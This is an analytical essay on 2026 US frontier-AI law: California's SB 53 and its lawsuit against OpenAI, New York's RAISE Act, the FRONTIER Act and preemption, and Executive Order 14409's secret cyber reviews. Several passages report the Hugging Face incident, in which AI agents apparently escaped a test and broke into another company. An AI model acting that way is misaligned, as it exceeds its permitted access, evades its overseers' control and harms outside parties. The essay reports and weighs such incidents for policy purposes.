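In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. OpenAI now wanted the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to watch for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. This would address part of the gap, because it would cover a model's conduct whether or not anyone had been hurt. It would also be expensive, and Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI could absorb the costs more easily than its competitors. The request may therefore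 serve the company's interests as well as public safety.

In February, Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Some form of auditing returned sooner, in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* describes as the first state framework for independent AI auditing. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* mentions the two bills only as measures to strengthen safeguards, so it is unclear from that report whether they build on SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Newsom also signed an executive order calling for research into a kill switch, one of the ideas in the bill he had vetoed.

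Attorney General Rob Bonta had meanwhile opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Around the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

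Neither of the claims that CBS News describes is specific to frontier AI. A public nuisance is a harm to the community at large, and the Unfair Competition Law applies to all kinds of businesses, so Bonta would not need to show that OpenAI's models were trained with more than 10^26 operations or that the attack was a critical safety incident. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he is asking for $2,500 per violation and a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and test them securely. SB 53 allows much larger fines, but it requires such monitoring and secure testing only if the developer's own framework promises them.

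## New York, Illinois and the bill in Congress

On 19 December 2025, less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. It defined a frontier model partly by the cost of training it, and its duties were tougher than California's. Hochul had already agreed with legislators to soften it, and an amendment in March 2026 replaced its definitions with California's. Illinois legislators passed a frontier bill in May. In July, two members of Congress introduced a bill that used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and would bar states from imposing many of these duties. President Trump had wanted to override state AI laws since 2025.

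### The law Hochul signed in December

The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), the version that Hochul signed, counted two kinds of model as frontier models:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million
- a model that a developer made from one of these by knowledge distillation, at a compute cost of more than $5 million

Knowledge distillation means using a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. It takes far less computing power than training the large model did, so a distilled model can be nearly as capable as a frontier model even if its training used well under 10^26 operations. "Compute cost" meant the price of the final training run at average published rates for cloud computing in the United States when training began. A company that owned its chips had to use the same rates.

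The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Summaries of the law disagree about these figures, possibly because an earlier New York State Senate print of the bill put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer instead.

A company that had trained one full-sized frontier model was a large developer, since that run alone cost more than $100 million. A company that only distilled other developers' models, at $6 million each, would have had no duties until it had made 17 distilled models. The distillation clause therefore applied mainly to the smaller, cheaper versions that large developers make of their own models.

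Unlike a pure compute threshold, the cost test would weaken as compute prices fell. A run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when cloud companies charge one dollar for every 10^18 operations. If the price halved, a developer could use twice as much compute before the law applied, so the law would cover fewer models even as they became more capable.

New York's December text also required more of developers than California's. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning death or serious injury for at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to report a frontier model that acted on its own without a user's request, if the incident was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face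 in July 2026, which California's emergency office considered outside SB 53, might well have been reportable under this rule.

### What the amendment changed

Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. On 27 March she signed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed and replaced the whole article. Legislators took the definitions of foundation model, frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident from SB 53. They dropped the cost test, the distillation clause and the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

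| | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute; distilled models over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
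| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney General and the state's emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

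The 90-day period in the original text ended on 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment that moved the start to 2027, so the stricter version was apparently in force for those eight days.

Switching from spending to revenue changes which companies count as large. Suppose a well-funded lab spends $300 million on the final training run of a model above 10^26 operations but has no product to sell. Under the December text, it was a large developer, subject to every duty. Under the amended law, it only has to publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, and it faces no fine if it does neither. But a company with $600 million in revenue from other businesses counts as large as soon as it trains a frontier model, however little the run cost.

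### What still differs from California

New York gave the job of overseeing frontier developers to a new office within a financial regulator. The office can adopt regulations, and it may require developers to publish or report more than the Act lists. California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53, and even changing the threshold there requires a new bill. New York's office cannot rewrite the Act's definitions either, but it could probably require reports on incidents that fall outside them.

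A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office. The statement lists the company's owners and contacts for officials, and the company must renew it every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed and divide its running costs among them. This is close to the registration that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, but the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in the category.

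New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, which is clearer than SB 53's undefined "discovery". New York also copied California's 24-hour warning for imminent danger.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical safety frameworks. Both laws list the same subjects, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, while California only requires them to describe how they approach it. This might make a vague framework easier to challenge in New York. Morrison Foerster also points out that New York's law lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections and exempts universities doing academic research.

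### Illinois and Utah

Illinois legislators passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes its aim as transparency and accountability for the largest models. The bill requires annual independent audits, which neither California's SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes. These audits would address the main criticism of SB 53, that nobody outside the company checks whether it follows its own framework.

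In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, proposed HB 286. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill with the now familiar combination of a 10^26-operation threshold and the heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those running a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to access would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers the right to sue.

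On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill with no votes against it, but it died in the Senate. The Republican administration had opposed a Republican's bill in a Republican-controlled state, over duties much like those large developers already had in California. Voters do not seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, who won the Republican primary for a State Senate seat in June with 69.5% of the vote, defeating a sitting senator. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

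### The White House campaign against state laws

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In 2025, a budget bill included a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

Trump kept pressing for the same result, declaring in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he issued Executive Order 14365. He told the Attorney General to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband fund that is not for building networks.

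A president cannot repeal a state law by order. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) follows a year of objections on this point by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Under the order, however, a state that keeps its law may face a lawsuit and lose federal money.

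The White House sent Congress its own legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on 20 March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. States would keep their general child protection laws.

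In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a draft statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act wherever the two conflict, even if Congress has never said so. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. By then Colorado had replaced its Act, which dealt with AI in general rather than frontier models, with a weaker law that relies on notices to the public. It did so before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and from xAI. With Colorado's change and Utah's decision to drop its bill after a letter, the administration has had some success without winning a case.

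### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Only Congress could settle the matter. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's frontier provisions: transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification organisations. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft also had chapters on subjects such as AI literacy and would have written CAISI, the government's testing centre, into law.

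The draft would have suspended a range of state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper thought it could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers, but the Washington Examiner reported that it would not preempt Illinois's. DLA Piper's reading seems more likely, because the draft restricted duties on developers and the state laws consist mostly of such duties.

Most of the criticism was about this clause. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft would replace a floor for state AI laws with a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group also ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the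 best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would preempt state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill on 23 July. H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, deals only with frontier AI. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) again defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into three tiers. To be in either of the upper two, a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test, counting its affiliates and the past 36 months.

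| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

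Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. A company that breaks the transparency or reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation. Unlike in California and New York, this applies even to companies in the smallest tier.

Obernolte and Trahan also widened the definition of a critical safety incident. The state laws count theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if somebody is hurt, but the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. A developer whose agents escaped from a test and broke into another company would probably have to report a loss of control, though the bill does not define that term. The bill's text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

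### Audits of compliance and of adequacy

The yearly audit for large developers checks whether a company follows its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents and interview staff, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

An audit of this kind cannot show whether the framework itself is adequate, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months and recommend corrections, and the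 developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do about them.

Under the Seoul commitments and SB 53, the developer judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Here an outsider would make that judgement, at least for the richest companies. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard sets no upper limit on the risk, so an organisation that expected a model to cure several diseases could accept a danger that it would reject in a model for writing advertisements. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk.

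The developer also chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. The Commerce Department could revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor approved turn out to be unsafe. But people harmed by a model could not sue the assessor for careless work, only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

The Secretary of Commerce could order developers in any tier to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

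This makes the FRONTIER Act stronger than any of the state laws on what happens to a dangerous model, but it is weaker on keeping its definitions current. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds every two years and consider better algorithms. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the Under Secretary may only raise it. If a model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations were able to help a novice build a weapon, only Congress could bring it into the category.

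### The clause barring state duties

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. These areas make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill. The word "new" is ambiguous. It might protect duties that states had already enacted, but the section bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it would block existing duties too. The June draft's three-year limit is gone, so the ban would be permanent.

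States could still apply laws that do not single out AI developers. The California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive because it relies on general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. States could also regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

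*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the bar on state rules as matched to the functions that the federal law takes over. The two do cover the same subjects, but the bar covers more companies. The federal duties apply to developers of models above 10^26 operations, while the bar protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A company whose model used 9 x 10^25 operations and turned out to be good at designing pathogens would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and no state could require it to disclose its test results on catastrophic risks or report a related incident. This gap would matter more as algorithms improve, because the threshold cannot be lowered.

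### The floor proposal and the rival plans

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep more protective ones. The bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. She had not yet released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

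If the federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide whether it or the state law is more protective, and the answer can differ from clause to clause. California allows 15 days for an incident report and the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, so the federal deadline would presumably replace California's. But a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and only $200 million in AI spending must publish a framework in California and would not have to under the federal bill, so California's stricter requirement would stay in force. Unless the bill includes a clear rule, judges would have to make these comparisons.

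On the same day as Trahan's summary, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced another bipartisan proposal in the House (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. His AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in compute to train, the figure New York abandoned, if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership*, 2026). It would apply only to systems offered to outside customers, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The bill would not have covered the Hugging Face attack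 on both counts, because the attack began inside a test with an unreleased model.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, would sort AI companies by value rather than compute. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that under her framework, companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new agency. She has not said what makes a business an "AI company".

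Anthropic has circulated a draft bill too. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research is above $1 billion. A lab that spends $2 billion a year on AI research and has no revenue would meet this test but would not be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, which requires revenue as well. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on the same three subjects as section 9(b). It would let the government block a model only by asking a federal judge, which is harder than using the Commerce Secretary's orders under the FRONTIER Act.

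### One national standard, or the states' own

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has made the most specific case for a single standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

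Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, warned at a panel on 1 December that states may define the same AI product differently, and that small businesses could leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

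These points have little force against the frontier laws. New York's law copies California's definition, and small businesses do not train models with 10^26 operations. The 131 new laws cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to chatbots, and most of them would remain in force under section 9(b). Unlike the age-checking laws Schruers cited, the frontier laws do not contradict each other. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in both states. New York's office may also accept a developer's reports under federal rules that are at least as strict.

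The industry's stronger argument is that future state rules could diverge. New York's office can add requirements, Illinois wants audits, and nothing obliges a fourth state to use the same definitions. Several slightly different audits would take up a lot of safety testers' time. Catastrophic risks are also a national matter, since a model trained in California can harm people in Ohio. Fiefia himself said on the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states handle matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 divides the work in roughly the same way.

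The states answer that Congress has not passed anything. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", where legislators can try out rules that Congress may later copy. Much of the FRONTIER Act is copied from SB 53. Fiefia also objected to the three-year freeze in the June draft, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Butler, on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave ordinary conflicts between state and federal law to the courts.

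A federal law as strong as the FRONTIER Act would be a good exchange for the state laws as they are today, because it adds outside audits and a power to stop a dangerous model. But states would lose the ability to correct mistakes. SB 53's definition of an incident failed to cover the most serious AI incident of its first year, and California can fix that with a single bill. Under section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, it would have to wait for Congress. If the federal law set only a minimum standard, states could still make such corrections, but the industry would lose some of the uniformity it wants.

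### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Congress is now much less likely to pass a bill that simply displaces state law. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject federal standards that states could not exceed, and he is drafting a bill that would set minimum standards for testing and auditing.

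Trump could still veto a bill with a floor, which would give him little of what he has asked for since 2025. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on those figures Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise, and Obernolte's hesitation over Trahan's changes suggests that the compromise between the two may not hold. H.R. 9925 expires with the old Congress in early January, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

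States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats also took six more governorships and full control of six more state governments, where legislators can take up frontier bills without waiting for Congress. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.

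## The "covered frontier model" in the June 2026 executive order

The federal government already had its own frontier category while Congress debated whose rules should apply. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security. It introduced the "covered frontier model", a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by early August but had not published it by mid-October. By then Trump had also told federal agencies to call AI of every kind "super intelligence".

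### From Mythos to the signed order

Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and his administration had mostly left developers alone since. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview changed that in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. An attacker with such a model could break into systems faster than anyone could repair them, but a defender who got it first could find and fix the flaws.

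Anthropic therefore gave the model to about 50 organisations instead of the public. It widened the group to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. OpenAI had meanwhile announced its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Private companies were deciding which organisations got a head start on attackers, and the order gives the government a part in that decision.

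Officials changed their minds several times about how much to ask of developers. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. By late May, the review was voluntary but could last 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Trump then called off the release of that version because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness.

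Axios describes the cancelled version as stricter, but *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed text "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both descriptions are fair. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, finds only two notable differences between the May draft and the final order. The final order cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

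David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could run the review alongside their other release preparations. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quotes him saying that the 30 days are calendar days, not business days.

### How section 3 works

The reviews come from section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave three departments 60 days to set them up: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

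The departments' first job was to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The tests are secret, but one might put a model inside a copy of a company's network and record how far it gets without human help. They also had to decide how well a model must perform to count as a covered frontier model.

The order is ambiguous about who has final authority over that threshold. Trump assigned "such a determination" to the director of the NSA immediately after mentioning both the threshold and the designation of models, so the phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model passes it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that one official would write the standard and judge who meets it. The director is required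 to consult CISA and two White House advisers but not the Commerce Department, even though Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, was already the industry's main contact for tests of frontier models.

The remaining steps need the developer's cooperation. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets. The developer and the government can also work together to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

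The 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and the public release. For example, if a developer gave a model to the government on 1 March and to a group of banks and power companies on 31 March, and those companies needed six weeks to repair their systems, the public release would come in the middle of May.

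Biden's "dual-use foundation model" was mainly a label for danger, but Trump's "covered frontier model" also marks a model that the government wants defenders to have. In the order, Trump told CISA to help public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The operators include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the industry. If a model flags 5,000 possible flaws in widely used software, the clearinghouse is meant to check which are real, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the repairs.

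Under its final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but they can still use another law to hold a model back. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that in the two months after the signing, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. In the same period, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before a wider release.

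### How it differs from a compute threshold

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes "frontier model" as a label with a changing meaning, which European and American state laws define by compute. Executive Order 14409 instead defines it by performance on a test.

| | California's SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | More than 10^26 operations in training | Results on classified cyber tests |
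| Who works out whether a model qualifies | The developer | The NSA director |
| When the answer is available | Before training | Once there is a model to test |
| What follows | Compulsory publication and incident reports | Optional government access for up to 30 days |

The two approaches can cover entirely different models. California's law would apply to a model trained with 10^27 operations that is superb at medicine and mediocre at hacking, but not to one trained with 4 x 10^25 that can break into most corporate networks. The executive order would presumably cover only the second, which is also the model that should worry a cybersecurity agency. A capability test also doesn't become outdated, as a compute threshold does, when better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

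But the order tests only for hacking ability, whereas Anderljung and colleagues and Biden had also counted biological weapons and loss of control. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus would not receive the NSA's designation as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. In September, Anthropic reported that it had stopped several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

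A developer also can't calculate in advance whether its model will qualify, because test results depend on how much time and which tools the testers give the model, and on whether they switch off its safeguards. Biden's definition applied regardless of safeguards, while Trump's order leaves it to the classified process to decide whether they count.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the threshold moves. Sacks wrote that the reviews should apply "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not to every new version, but the order contains no such condition. If the threshold is fixed, nearly every flagship model, including minor updates, would qualify once the leading developers had passed it. If the NSA looks for a step change, a model that only equals Mythos might escape review, even if its developer had much weaker safeguards. The definitions of 2023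 were also divided between fixed and moving standards, but those definitions were public.

### What has happened since the August deadline

The framework was due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that the industry would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details. The White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the administration does not plan to release the details.

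Most of what the public knows comes from leaks. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports what three sources told Axios. They said that the reviews are for closed models, that the models are kept in secure environments during the review, and that company employees face limits on using them until the review ends. If the last detail is right, the review burdens developers more than Sacks suggested, because they use their newest models in their own work.

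American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Semafor cites a Politico report that lower-cost AI software is exempt too. The open-weight exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use and cut off an attacker, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so review before release matters more for open models. If open models were too weak to reach the threshold, they wouldn't need an exemption.

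In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted its new model Astra for review and that the process had been "productive". This is good evidence that at least one leading developer takes part, but it doesn't show that the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even say who participated. By mid-October no model was publicly known to have been designated and no list of companies that had agreed to the framework was public, though the NSA could have designated several models without anyone outside the process knowing.

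In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether a developer in the programme can share its models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models.

### Too close to licensing, or too weak

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. According to Mondaq's similar analysis, the order stops short of requiring approval but appears intended to achieve much the same result through voluntary participation. The law firm Skadden thinks the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). A company that has built a 30-day review into its release schedule would find it harder to argue later that a mandatory review is impossible.

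Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried more about favouritism. He said the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Shortly before the Mythos preview, the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. Officials who wanted to punish such a company could take the full 30 days and object to its proposed partners, while letting a friendlier rival through in a week. A secret process would make such discrimination very hard to prove.

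The administration answers fears of licensing by pointing to the bar on it in section 3. Sacks added that the shorter review need not delay anyone. The industry has partly accepted these assurances. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that Victoria Espinel, who runs the Business Software Alliance, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach". But the bar limits only what section 3 authorises, so it does not reassure a company that expects trouble under export control law if it declines the review.

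Other critics object that the order requires too little. A developer can ignore the framework without violating the order. Even if a developer takes part and its model does badly in the tests, section 3 gives the government no power to delay the release or require fixes. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but Executive Order 14409 has no comparable provision.

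Even some people who support reviews before release have complained about the secrecy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has "a right to know" how the government interprets the law. The White House did not respond to CBS's requests for comment.

Semafor's columnist defended the government, arguing that the reviews mainly give it a head start on new capabilities, which it would want to keep private because they affect its own cyber operations. He also argued that there is little to hide, since nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If he is right, the framework is closer to an intelligence programme than to a safety inspection, and a completed review does not certify that a model is safe.

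De Mooy accepts that reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities is reasonable, and her proposal addresses the argument for secrecy. Export rules for encryption used to depend on a published number, the length of the key in bits. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, and the government's methods for assessing encryption stayed classified. She suggests the same for AI, with a public screen based on compute or capability followed by secret tests. This seems right. A developer could train a model on the test questions, and an enemy could learn from them what the NSA considers difficult. Those are good reasons to hide the questions, but they don't justify hiding which kinds of model the government wants to see.

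The Federation of American Scientists proposes a check on the NSA. Research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluation standards, and the government would keep the final decision. These centres have staff with security clearances and take no money from AI developers. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that organisations such as rural hospitals can find out whether they qualify.

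### "Super intelligence"

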